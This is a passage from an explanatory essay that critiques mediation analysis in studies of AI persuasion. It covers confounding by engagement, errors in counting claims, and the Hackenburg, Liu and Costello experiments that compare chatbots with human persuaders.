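2. The covariance of claims and ratings is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, all of it due to engagement.
3. The estimated value of a claim is b = 2/10 = 0.2 points.
4. The estimated indirect effect is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points.
5. The estimated direct effect is 3 − 2 = 1 point, and the proportion mediated is two thirds.

| | World A | World B |
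|---|---|---|
| True effect of one claim | 0.2 points | 0 |
| True effect of the prompt by other routes | 1 point | 3 points |
| Estimated effect of one claim | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Estimated direct effect | 1 point | 1 point |
| Estimated proportion mediated | two thirds | two thirds |
| True proportion mediated | two thirds | 0 |

The comparison of Beth and Carol explains the missing 2 points. In World B, people who meet 11 claims under the plain prompt have 5 more than that prompt's average, and their engagement is on average 5 × 2/10 = 1 unit above the mean. People who meet 11 under the information prompt have 5 fewer than that prompt's average, and their engagement is on average 1 unit below the mean. The first group's average rating is therefore 51.2 + 1 = 52.2, and the second group's is 54.2 − 1 = 53.2. The prompt adds 3 points, but at equal counts it appears to add only 1,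 because the information-prompt group is 2 units less engaged. This gap in engagement is the same at every number of claims.

A better regression wouldn't help. World A's conversations contained either 4 or 20 claims only to keep the arithmetic short. The two worlds would produce exactly the same distribution of prompts, claims and ratings if World A's counts varied as they do in World B, all the variables followed bell curves, and the ratings were equally noisy in both worlds. No statistical test on those three variables could then distinguish the two worlds.

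Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the problem with two calculus students. Alexa is in a class randomly chosen to have weekly quizzes, and Siri is in a class without them. Knowing only this, one would bet on Alexa to do better in the exam, since quizzes probably make students study more. But suppose both studied for 28 hours. Siri did so without quizzes to push her, so she probably likes mathematics more and is now the better bet. Among students who studied for the same number of hours, being in the class with quizzes is a sign of liking mathematics less, even though the quizzes do no harm. Similarly, when the number of claims is equal, having received the information prompt is a sign of lower engagement.

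Simonsohn also simulates a mediator that has no effect but appears to account for the whole effect of the treatment. The same happens in World B if each unit of engagement adds 1.5 points to the rating instead of 1. The covariance is then 3, each claim appears to add 0.3 points to the rating, and the claims appear to account for all 3 points of the prompt's effect.

Confounding can also make the estimated effect of claims too low. People who disagree strongly may stay longer to argue, see more claims and change their views less. If U is argumentativeness, and each unit of it adds 2 claims but lowers the rating by 1 point, the estimated value of a claim is −0.2 points. The claims then appear to reduce the prompt's effect by 2 points, and the estimated direct effect rises to 5. Real studies probably include both kinds of participant. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who had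 seen the chatbot's instructions talked longer and their views moved half as far, which suggests that arguing back can matter a good deal. So confounding doesn't by itself show that an estimate is too high.

Psychologists have long been warned about this problem. Simonsohn notes that Judd and Kenny discussed it in 1981, but that Baron and Kenny's famous 1986 article doesn't mention it. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) welcomed the growing use of experiments to study mediators, but argued that even experiments can't overcome some threats to inference that arise mainly in mediation analysis. They concluded that learning about mediators is far harder than earlier research had suggested and takes a programme of experiments designed for the purpose. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, Bullock and Green (2021) wrote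 that researchers had largely ignored decades of such criticism from statisticians.

In World B, the researcher could correct the estimate by measuring engagement and adding it to the regression. The estimated value of a claim would then fall to zero. But engagement during the conversation is a post-treatment variable, since a dull prompt can bore people. The researcher therefore needs a measure from before the conversation, such as a question about interest in politics or the length of the participant's written explanation of her view. Measuring a characteristic before the treatment avoids post-treatment bias, but the question may change how people respond to the treatment. For example, someone who has just described herself as very interested in politics may make more effort in the chat. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues,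 2025) analyses this trade-off.

Any such measure captures engagement only partly. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (Cheng, Guo and Liu, 2022) proposes using a neural network to infer the hidden confounder from imperfect indicators of it. Cheng and colleagues report that their method beats existing ones on synthetic and partly synthetic data. On real data, it works only if the indicators reflect the hidden variable well enough for the network to reconstruct it. Nobody can check this without measuring the hidden variable, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction is a weak basis for conclusive causal claims.

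### When the prompt changes the confounder

Researchers can avoid the problem of engagement by comparing whole groups. To estimate the value of a claim, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average final rating for each of the eight prompts. They found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in engagement between participants can't produce that slope, because random assignment gives every prompt about the same mix of engaged and bored participants.

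But the slope includes the effects of everything else that differs between the prompts. In World B, the average conversation under the information prompt has 10 more claims and ends 3 points higher. That also gives 0.3 points per claim, even though the claims have no effect. (The match with the published figure is a coincidence.) If the information prompt also leads to longer messages or better arguments, a comparison of group averages counts their effects as effects of the claims.

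Length and quality are post-treatment confounders because the prompt changes them and they affect both the number of claims and opinion. Measuring message length in the individual conversations and adding it to the regression isn't enough to recover the natural indirect effect.

The difficulty is in estimating Y(1, M(0)), the rating a participant would give under the information prompt if she saw only as many claims as she would have seen under the plain prompt. In this hypothetical conversation, her messages are as long as they would be under the information prompt, but the number of claims depends on how long they would have been under the plain prompt. To average over participants, researchers have to know how these two lengths are related within the same person. Hong, Yang and Qin (2021), in *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies*, describe this as a missing data problem,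 because researchers observe only one of the two lengths for each person.

Suppose that under each prompt, half of the participants get long messages and half get short ones. The plain prompt leads to 12 claims in conversations with long messages and 4 in those with short messages, and the information prompt leads to 20 and 12. Under the information prompt, each claim adds 0.3 points if the messages are long, perhaps because they leave room to explain it, and 0.1 points if they are short. The claims then add an average of 3.6 points under the information prompt, half of 20 × 0.3 plus half of 12 × 0.1. What they would add if each person met her plain-prompt number depends on who gets the long messages:

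- If the same people get long messages under both prompts, the claims would add half of 12 × 0.3 plus half of 4 × 0.1, or 2 points. The natural indirect effect is 1.6 points.
- If the people who get long messages under one prompt get short ones under the other, the claims would add half of 4 × 0.3 plus half of 12 × 0.1, or 1.2 points. The natural indirect effect is 2.4 points.

Both cases produce the same data. Even with a million participants, the indirect effect could lie anywhere between 1.6 and 2.4 points.

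The ambiguity disappears if an extra claim changes opinion by the same amount in long and short messages and under both prompts, because then only the average length under each prompt matters, and the experiment measures that. A researcher who assumes this, and that nothing else confounds claims and opinion, can use linear regressions. She estimates how many claims the prompt adds by regressing claims on the prompt alone, estimates the effect of each claim by regressing opinion on prompt, claims and length, and multiplies the two. The first regression must omit length, because it should count the claims that the prompt adds by making messages longer.

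Robins proved a more general result by assuming that switching the prompt has the same direct effect on a person however many claims she meets. According to Imai and colleagues, a researcher can either assume that there are no post-treatment confounders, or allow for the ones she has measured and add Robins's assumption, which they note other statisticians have called "very restrictive and unrealistic". Both assumptions are hard to believe for chatbots. It would be very unusual for a prompt to change nothing relevant except the number of claims. A well-explained claim is also probably more persuasive than a bare one, so if a prompt improves the explanations, its direct effect probably depends on how many claims there are.

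Interventional effects replace each person's own M(0) with a random draw from the plain prompt's claim counts. They don't require knowing both lengths for the same person, but they answer a different question. Hong and colleagues keep the natural indirect effect, calculate it for each plausible correlation between the two unknown values, and report the range. Their example is a trial with 694 welfare applicants in Riverside, California, of a programme that pushed mothers of young children to find work, partly by threatening sanctions. The programme raised employment from 40% to 65%, and researchers wanted to know how much of its effect on the mothers' depression ran through employment. But it also cut the welfare payments that mothers received in the first year, and those payments were related to whether they found work. Hong and colleagues found that the original results were sensitive to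 this kind of confounding.

A similar analysis could work for message length. Some people took part in the 2025 experiments more than once, so researchers could check how well the length of the messages a person gets under one prompt predicts the length under another, and use the result to narrow the range. Argument quality is much harder to measure than length, and whatever a quality score misses remains an unmeasured confounder.

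### Errors in the count

GPT-4o counts the claims and makes mistakes, though we have so far treated the number of claims as known. To check its counts, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages. The average of their two counts for each message had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's count (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90).

Random counting errors make claims look less persuasive than they are. Suppose that GPT-4o's count is the true count plus an error that is unrelated to the true count, the prompt and the rating. The reliability of the count, λ, is the share of its variance that is real, among people with the same prompt:

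λ = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(error))

With a as the number of claims the prompt adds, b as the true value of a claim and c′ as the true direct effect, the regressions then give:

Estimated value of a claim = λb

Estimated indirect effect = λab

Estimated direct effect = c′ + (1 − λ)ab

The errors average out across a group, so they don't bias the estimate of a or of the total effect. Any underestimate of the indirect effect therefore inflates the estimate of the direct effect by the same amount.

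If the fact-checkers' averages are exactly right, λ is the square of the correlation, or 0.76. In World A, the estimated indirect effect would then fall from 2 points to 1.5, the direct effect would rise from 1 to 1.5, and the proportion mediated would drop from two thirds to a half. If the fact-checkers' averages are as noisy as GPT-4o's counts, and their errors are independent, λ is the correlation, 0.87. The proportion mediated would then be 58%.

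But λ could be much lower than either figure in the full data. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the 198 messages so that their counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10, while the average message in the full data has only 0.7 claims. A wide spread raises the correlation, since it's easy to agree that a message with nine claims has more than a message with none. If the true counts from 0 to 10 are equally common, their variance is 10, and a λ of 0.76 implies that the errors have a variance of about 3.2. If the counts in ordinary messages had a variance of 2 and the errors stayed the same size, λ would be only 0.38. It is probably higher than that, because there is less to miscount in a message with few claims.

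The regressions also use claim totals for whole conversations, whereas the fact-checkers counted claims in single messages. Independent errors partly cancel when eight messages are added together, but consistent errors, such as splitting every statistic into two claims when the topic is tax, do not. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test can't show whether the counts are equally good for other models. Errors that differ between prompts would be worse than random ones. If GPT-4o misses claims inside stories, the measured gap between the storytelling and information prompts is too large, and the estimated indirect effect may be too large as well.

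Dividing the estimate by λ corrects for random errors in the count, but it only recovers the estimate that a perfect count would have given. In World B, that estimate is 0.2 points per claim, although the true effect is zero.

### How much confounding would it take?

A researcher who can't rule out confounding can still calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn her conclusion. Imai and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis with a single number, ρ. It is the correlation between the variation in claims that the prompt doesn't explain and the variation in ratings that the prompt and the true effect of the claims don't explain. ρ is zero under sequential ignorability, but it is positive in World B because engagement contributes to both kinds of unexplained variation.

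The data contain no information about ρ. Imai and colleagues prove that if the researcher has only randomised the prompt and assumes linear equations, every value of ρ between −1 and 1 is compatible with the data, and so is every possible size of the indirect effect. She therefore has to try different values of ρ and see what happens to the estimate:

Natural indirect effect = (a × σ_Y / σ_M) × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

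Here σ_M and σ_Y are the standard deviations of claims and ratings among people with the same prompt, and r is the correlation between claims and ratings among those people. All three can be calculated from the data. The indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ equals r, which means that confounding would have to account for all of the observed correlation.

This example assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points among people with the same prompt, which is an invented value but not an extreme one for a scale from 0 to 100. It also assumes that the number of claims varies as much in World A as in World B, with a variance of 10 and so a standard deviation of 3.16. If each claim is worth 0.2 points, r is 0.2 × 3.16 / 15, or about 0.04.

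| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect in World A |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 6.8 points |
| 0 | 2.0 points |
| 0.02 | 1.1 points |
| 0.04 | about 0 |
| 0.10 | −2.8 points |

A residual correlation of about 0.04 is enough to erase the estimate, or about 0.08 with the wider spread of claims from the original World A. World B shows how little confounding a correlation of 0.04 requires. Engagement there explains 40% of the variance in claims but, if ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, less than 0.5% of the variance in ratings. Someone whose engagement is one standard deviation above average ends up one point higher on a 100-point scale. A difference that small would be hard to notice, and it's easy to think of characteristics that could produce it.

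In the Ku Klux Klan study that Imai and colleagues reanalysed, the estimated effect would keep its direction unless ρ fell below −0.68. The mediator, concern for public order, was closely related to tolerance of the Klan, so only strong confounding could explain the relationship away. The most obvious confounder, conservatism, would also have pushed ρ upwards, because it was likely to raise both concern for public order and sympathy for the Klan. We can't be similarly reassured about engagement, because it could easily raise both the number of claims and persuasion, which would make claims look more effective than they are.

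The Klan study had 136 participants, and studies of AI persuasion often have thousands. With 10,000 participants, a correlation of 0.04 is about four standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant by any usual test. But a larger sample makes the estimate of r more precise without making r larger, and the size of r determines how much confounding the conclusion can withstand. When opinions vary as much as they do on political questions and each claim moves them by a fraction of a point, a researcher can be nearly certain that claims and persuasion are correlated and still be unable to rule out a weak confounder as the reason.

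This analysis covers only characteristics participants had before they received a prompt, such as engagement or ideology. Length and quality would add further confounding.

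## Is it the number of claims, or the length and speed of the messages?

Longer messages usually contain more facts, so an AI that makes more claims than a person generally also writes more. It generally replies sooner too, and any of these differences could make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) investigated them in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* by making an AI write as briefly and as slowly as a human.

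The study comprises four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Three experiments were about political opinions and one was about donations to charity. The political experiments used the same design as the 2025 experiments, with ten UK policies, but some participants were randomly assigned to chat with a human persuader instead of an AI. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all the persuasive ones followed the information prompt.

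The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They voted on which policies to argue, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the first experiment, the AI still moved opinion 6.0 points further than they did.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this lead came from throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each one. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. They hypothesized that higher throughput lets the AI fit more checkable claims into a conversation, and that these claims persuade people. They call the number of checkable claims "claim density", but like information density, it is a count per conversation and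 not a rate.

### An AI at human speed

The second experiment included a constrained AI, which had to match the debaters' message length and writing time. The delay was easy to impose. For each message, a program drew a waiting time from a bell curve centred on 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

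Target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample they had already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. Adjusting the target this way brought the overall average to 55 words, though messages in individual conversations could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

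Forty-three of the debaters also returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before each message | under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
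| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 4.6 (inferred) |
| Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI | – | −4.2 points | −4.1 points |

Under the constraint, the AI lost 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which was its entire lead over the coached debaters. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence of the effect of the constraint as a whole. The AI's lead over these debaters therefore depended on writing long messages, writing them quickly, or something that follows from one of the two.

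But the constraint changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The 4.2-point loss could come entirely from the 25 missing claims, entirely from the missing explanations and examples, or entirely from the waiting. The study had no condition in which the AI wrote short messages instantly or long ones slowly, so we can't tell how much of the loss each one caused. In mediation analysis, the 4.2 points are a total effect, and the number of claims is one of several possible mediators.

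The human speed that the AI had to match also depended partly on the rules. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed the persuaders down. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers would reply in less than 95 seconds, but it's unclear how much more persuasive that would make her.

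### Time and room to argue back

Delay could affect persuasion even if every message stayed the same. Conversations with the AI averaged roughly six and a half turns with or without the constraint, so a participant talking to the constrained AI spent about ten minutes waiting. During that time she could think of objections, look something up or lose interest. If the AI replied instantly, she would have a new message to read as soon as she sent her own.

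The number of claims in each message also matters here. The unconstrained AI made nearly six claims per message and the constrained AI made about two. Someone can answer two claims in a short reply, but few people would type out answers to six. If she leaves four unanswered, she may feel that she has lost the argument, or she may never get around to questioning them. In that case, the extra claims would persuade because they come faster than she answers them, and the same claims spread over a longer conversation would persuade less.

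Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warned some people about the chatbot's aims. Those people had longer conversations and changed their opinions less, which is indirect evidence that arguing back matters. However, the study didn't vary how much time people had. A wait could also help a persuader, because a partner who takes a minute and a half to reply may seem to be thinking about the matter.

### What participants thought of their partners

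After each conversation, participants rated their partner on seven items, on a scale from 0 to 100. The hypothesis about claims predicts that the constraint should mostly lower the ratings related to information. Ratings of the partner's argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5.

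Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the constraint acts primarily on informational content rather than on warmth or rapport. Enjoyment did not fall as much as learning did, which counts against the explanation that the slow AI persuaded less only because people disliked talking to it.

The ratings are much less useful for distinguishing the effect of claims from that of length. A 294-word message that explains one fact thoroughly could also seem more instructive and better argued than a 55-word message containing the same fact. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell more than half as far as the informational ratings, so the constraint clearly affected more than information. Participants also gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had just been persuaded had a reason to call the arguments strong. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their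 donation experiment, where participants rated the AI above professional fundraisers on all 14 items about how it had tried to persuade them.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference is consistent with new information persuading people, since those who knew less had more to learn. But they may also have had weaker opinions and responded more to any kind of persuasion.

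### Fewer claims, but more per word

The published averages also imply a claim rate for each AI. In a conversation of about six and a half messages, the unconstrained AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and made 37 claims, or 1.9 per 100 words. The constrained AI wrote about 350 words and made 12 claims, or 3.4 per 100 words. The constraint cut the number of claims by two thirds but raised the claim rate by about three quarters, and persuasion fell.

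The more persuasive AI was therefore less dense, in the ordinary sense of the word. If packing more facts into each sentence made AI persuasive, the constrained AI should have been more persuasive than the unconstrained one, unless its short messages and long waits did more harm than its higher claim rate did good. The constrained AI made fewer claims in total and was less persuasive, as the hypothesis requires. But it also wrote fewer words, so this result can't show which of the two mattered.

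The higher claim rate also means that each claim came with less explanation. The unconstrained AI used about 52 words per claim and the constrained AI about 30. A model that has to cut its message by four fifths will probably keep the statistic and drop the explanation of why it matters. The constrained AI's 12 claims may therefore have been less persuasive, on average, than the unconstrained AI's 37. If so, comparing the two totals would overstate the effect of removing 25 claims alone.

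### Thirteen conditions on a line

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the average number of claims with the persuasive effect across 13 conditions from the first two experiments, which included the groups of human persuaders and the different versions of the AI. They used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same number of points to the predicted effect. Claims predicted persuasion very well. The fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89), though this doesn't show why the conditions varied. R² was also 0.89 within the human groups and 0.90 within the versions of the AI.

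A fit this close could easily arise even if claims had no effect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared randomly assigned prompts across the same set of models. In the 2026 contest, every AI followed the information prompt, so the number of claims varied mainly because the persuaders were different. Debaters made more claims than ordinary people, but they had also spent years learning to argue and had studied the issues in advance. One AI model may make more claims than another because it is more capable overall. Randomly assigning participants makes the estimated persuasive effect of each condition trustworthy, but it doesn't separate the effect of a persuader's claims from the effect of the persuader's other abilities.

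The fits within humans and within AI also rest on few comparisons. The human fit uses only four groups of persuaders: random laypeople, the best performers from a tournament of laypeople, debaters, and coached debaters. With four points, two unrelated variables would produce an R² of at least 0.89 about 6% of the time. The AI fit includes the constrained AI, which made a third as many claims as the unconstrained versions and persuaded much less. Much of that fit may therefore reflect the same bundled comparison.

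Among the human persuaders, those who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the pattern isn't confined to differences between people and machines. But people who know a lot about an issue can both cite more facts and answer objections better, so the same doubt applies.

### The gap that disappears

If claims explain why AI beats humans, an AI and a human who make the same number of claims should be equally persuasive. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression to the individual conversations, which can be written as:

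Final rating = β × log(claims) + δ × human + adjustments for initial rating, issue and so on

Here "human" is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI, and δ is how much more persuasive humans are than AI when the number of claims is equal. δ was −0.9 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 1.1) without the constrained AI and 1.4 points (−0.1 to 3.0) with it. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and the paper calls the pattern "consistent with claim density accounting for much of AI's persuasive advantage".

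This is the difference method described earlier, with the type of persuader as the treatment, and it needs the same assumptions. If differences in engagement inflate β, the regression attributes part of the gap to claims even though they may not have caused that part. The AI also wrote several times as many words as the humans, so replacing claims with the logarithm of the word count might make the gap disappear too.

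The conditions also overlap very little in number of claims when the constrained AI is left out. The debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching, and the AI made 37. To compare them at equal numbers, the regression has to estimate how persuasive an AI would be with three claims or a debater with 37. If such conversations are rare, the answer depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling of the number of claims has the same effect on persuasion from three to 37.

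Adding the constrained AI improves the overlap and moves δ by 2.3 points. Humans now appear slightly more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims. If so, claims account for more than the AI's whole lead, and something else favours humans. Both confidence intervals include zero, but they are wide. Without the constrained AI, humans could still be 3 points behind at equal claims, which would leave unexplained half of the 6.0 points by which the debaters lost the first experiment.

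### Why did the coached debaters tie?

The results for the coached debaters may explain the estimate of 1.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3.0 claims to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims, more than twice as many, in messages of nearly the same length. Yet the estimated difference in persuasion between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

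If only the number of claims mattered, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by roughly 3.6 points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with 4.2 more points, or 2.6 points per doubling, and going from the coached debaters' 4.6 claims to the constrained AI's 12 is about 1.4 doublings. Using the smaller increase per doubling between the uncoached debaters and the unconstrained AI, the predicted lead is 2.3 points. Both predictions lie outside the confidence interval.

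The predicted lead is smaller if each claim, rather than each doubling, adds the same amount. The constraint removed 25 claims and 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, so 7.4 extra claims should give the constrained AI a lead of only 1.2 points. The interval includes that value, so a linear relationship can explain the tie. But it can't explain how far behind the random laypeople were. At 0.17 points per claim, a persuader who made no claims would be only 6.2 points behind the unconstrained AI, and the laypeople were 8.2 points behind (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 9.7).

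The claim rate doesn't explain the tie either. The coached debaters made fewer claims in messages about as long as the constrained AI's, so their claim rate was almost certainly lower too. They may have chosen better claims, answered the other person's points more directly or built more trust. The constrained AI may also have been unusually unpersuasive for its number of claims, because models that normally write 300 words had to fit their case into 55.

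The counts may also not be comparable. People write informally in chats, and a program may overlook a claim that a debater only hints at. If the true count were 12, the program would have missed more than 60% of the debaters' claims, which seems a lot, but a smaller error would still bring the predictions closer to the result. The gain from coaching fits the hypothesis reasonably well. A 54% increase in claims should add 1.0 to 1.6 points on the two slopes above, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.0 point, though the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5. Coaching also made the debaters' messages 19% longer.

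### Claims against words

The most direct attempt to separate claims from length is a model by Hackenburg and colleagues that includes both the number of claims and the number of words. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, which would be hard to explain if long messages persuaded only by looking thorough.

Collinearity is one of two statistical problems that limit what this comparison can show. It means that two predictors rise and fall together so closely that the data contain few cases of one without the other. To estimate what claims add at a given length, the model relies on long messages with few claims and short messages with many. If claims and words have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimate is about 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.9²)). A few unusual persuaders can then determine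 which predictor appears stronger.

The other problem is that a computer can count words almost perfectly, whereas counting claims takes judgement and is less accurate. Suppose that one standard deviation more claims adds 1 point and words add nothing, that the true number of claims has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of words, and that 76% of the variance in the claim count is real. A regression on both counts would estimate an effect of about 0.43 points per standard deviation of counted claims and about 0.56 per standard deviation of words. Words would appear to have the larger effect despite having none, because the word count carries information about the true number of claims that the claim count misses.

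This kind of error makes the published result more impressive, since claims came out ahead despite being harder to count. But even with accurate counts, both variables may only be stand-ins for the real cause, in which case the one that tracks it more closely would come out ahead.

For instance, people could be persuaded by the number of distinct reasons a message gives, whether or not anyone could check them. Suppose that one standard deviation more reasons adds 1 point, and that the number of reasons has a correlation of 0.91 with claims and 0.82 with words. Suppose also that claims and words are related only through the number of reasons. The regression would then attribute 0.67 points to claims and 0.32 to words. Claims would appear more than twice as important as words, though adding a claim without adding a reason would have no effect. The published comparison is therefore some evidence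 against sheer length, but it can't show that people are persuaded by checkable claims rather than by something else that claims track better than words do.

### When another mediator gets the credit

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on an earlier contest between AI and humans. People took a ten-question quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to talk them into the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human.

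To find out why, Liu and colleagues tested five features of the messages as mediators: total word count, emotional tone, and the frequency of hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally", which express the upper extreme of a scale. They did not test the number of factual claims.

When word count was the only feature in the model, its estimated indirect effect was 6.5 percentage points, most of Claude's advantage, although one of the two confidence intervals narrowly included zero. Only maximizers had a statistically significant indirect effect when all five features were included together. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead may be related to its tendency to make extremely confident claims.

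In the combined model, word count had a larger estimated indirect effect than maximizers, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The indirect effect through word count was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 10.9), about 60% of the total effect. The indirect effect through maximizers was significant at 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7), about 18% of the total.

Some of this imprecision probably arises because Claude's word counts overlapped so little with the humans'. Claude wrote about 620 more words per quiz taker than the humans did. The standard error of that figure implies a standard deviation of roughly 160 words within each group, so the group means were nearly four standard deviations apart. Very few quiz takers can have received as little text from Claude as they would have from a human, which makes it hard to separate the effect of words from the effect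 of having Claude as a partner. Maximizers overlapped much more, which made their smaller effect easier to detect.

A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek had no significant overall advantage on the questions the two experiments shared. The mediation model nevertheless estimated a positive indirect effect of 1.6 points through maximizers and a negative direct effect of 4.6 points through unmeasured features. Confident language may have helped DeepSeek while something else held it back, but this is not strong confirmation because it relies on an unknown disadvantage to explain why DeepSeek had no overall advantage. Liu and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and warn that maximizers may stand in for other features of AI writing.

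Hackenburg and colleagues checked the same three kinds of expression in their own contest. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three didn't reduce its lead. The first finding is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a regression that could be confounded. Since the AI used fewer maximizers than its opponents, using more of them can't explain its lead. Confidence could still matter more in a quiz, where a partner who sounds certain may know the answer. In the political contest, the number of claims could explain the AI's lead, since it made far more of them than the humans did, but it also wrote more words, so length could explain the lead too.

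## What happens when an AI is told to argue without facts?

A contest between different persuaders can't separate the effect of their claims from the effect of their other abilities. Researchers can avoid this by using the same chatbot throughout and telling it to leave out facts in a randomly chosen group of conversations. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this design with people who believed in conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale when the chatbot argued normally, and by 3.8 points when it had to argue without facts.

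Because a computer assigned the instructions at random, this is good evidence that the instruction made the chatbot less persuasive, but much weaker evidence that making fewer claims was the reason. The instruction removed a lot besides claims, and in the same experiment a chatbot that made a third fewer claims was at least as persuasive, as far as the data can show.

### One chatbot, eight conditions

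In the first experiment, 1,290 US adults each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. GPT-4 summarised each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true. The analysis includes only people whose first rating was at least 50, and the average was 82. Participants then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 and rated the same sentence again.

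In the Baseline condition, GPT-4 had instructions to talk her out of the theory by responding to her own reasons for believing it. Three other conditions changed what GPT-4 wrote:

- **No Facts:** GPT-4 had to persuade her without evidence or reasoning, but still make clear that it thought the theory was false.
- **Just-the-Facts:** GPT-4 had to inform her about the evidence instead of trying to persuade her.
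- **Concise:** GPT-4 had to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive".

| | Baseline | Just-the-Facts | Concise | No Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | 1,226 | 1,340 | 588 | 829 |
| Claims per conversation | 26.2 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 7.1 |
| Claims per 100 words | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Average fall in belief | 10.9 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Difference from Baseline | – | +0.6 | +2.7 | −7.2 |
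| 95% credible interval | – | −3.7 to 4.9 | −1.5 to 6.9 | −11.4 to −2.8 |

The differences in the table adjust for participants' initial ratings, so they don't exactly match the raw averages. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, given the statistical model and its starting assumptions.

The remaining four conditions changed how the researchers presented the AI or measured belief. For example, the researchers told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others that they were about to debate it. None of these conditions differed detectably from Baseline.

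Unlike the first experiment, the second, which had 903 people and used the newer GPT-5.2, included a group that talked about a neutral topic (firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs). Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points after a Baseline conversation. If ratings drifted by the same 1.4 points in the first experiment, the No Facts conversations lowered belief by only about 2.4 points, and the Baseline conversations by about 9.5.

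### What disappeared along with the facts

The No Facts prompt banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other strategy based on reason. A chatbot that follows it can't point out a contradiction or suggest a more ordinary explanation, even if that requires no checkable facts.

To find out what GPT-4 did instead, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies. They combined the ratings into five scores. Compared with Baseline, the No Facts messages differed as follows:

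| Score | What it covers | Change under No Facts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts & Evidence | contrary evidence, other explanations, flaws in logic | −1.90 |
| Sources & Experts | credible sources, expert consensus, further reading | −0.77 |
| Rapport / Common Ground | validation, shared values, attention to feelings | −0.03 |
| Harms & Empathy | effects of the belief on other people, harms of conspiracy beliefs | +0.58 |
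| Stories / Metaphors / Examples | anecdotes, analogies, illustrations | +1.83 |

GPT-4 cited credible sources in 80% of its first messages at Baseline and in 2% under No Facts. Appeals to empathy rose from 54% of first messages to 91%. When one participant said the US government carried out 9/11, GPT-4 asked the participant to imagine the heartache of the victims' families. The participant's rating was 60 both before and after the conversation.

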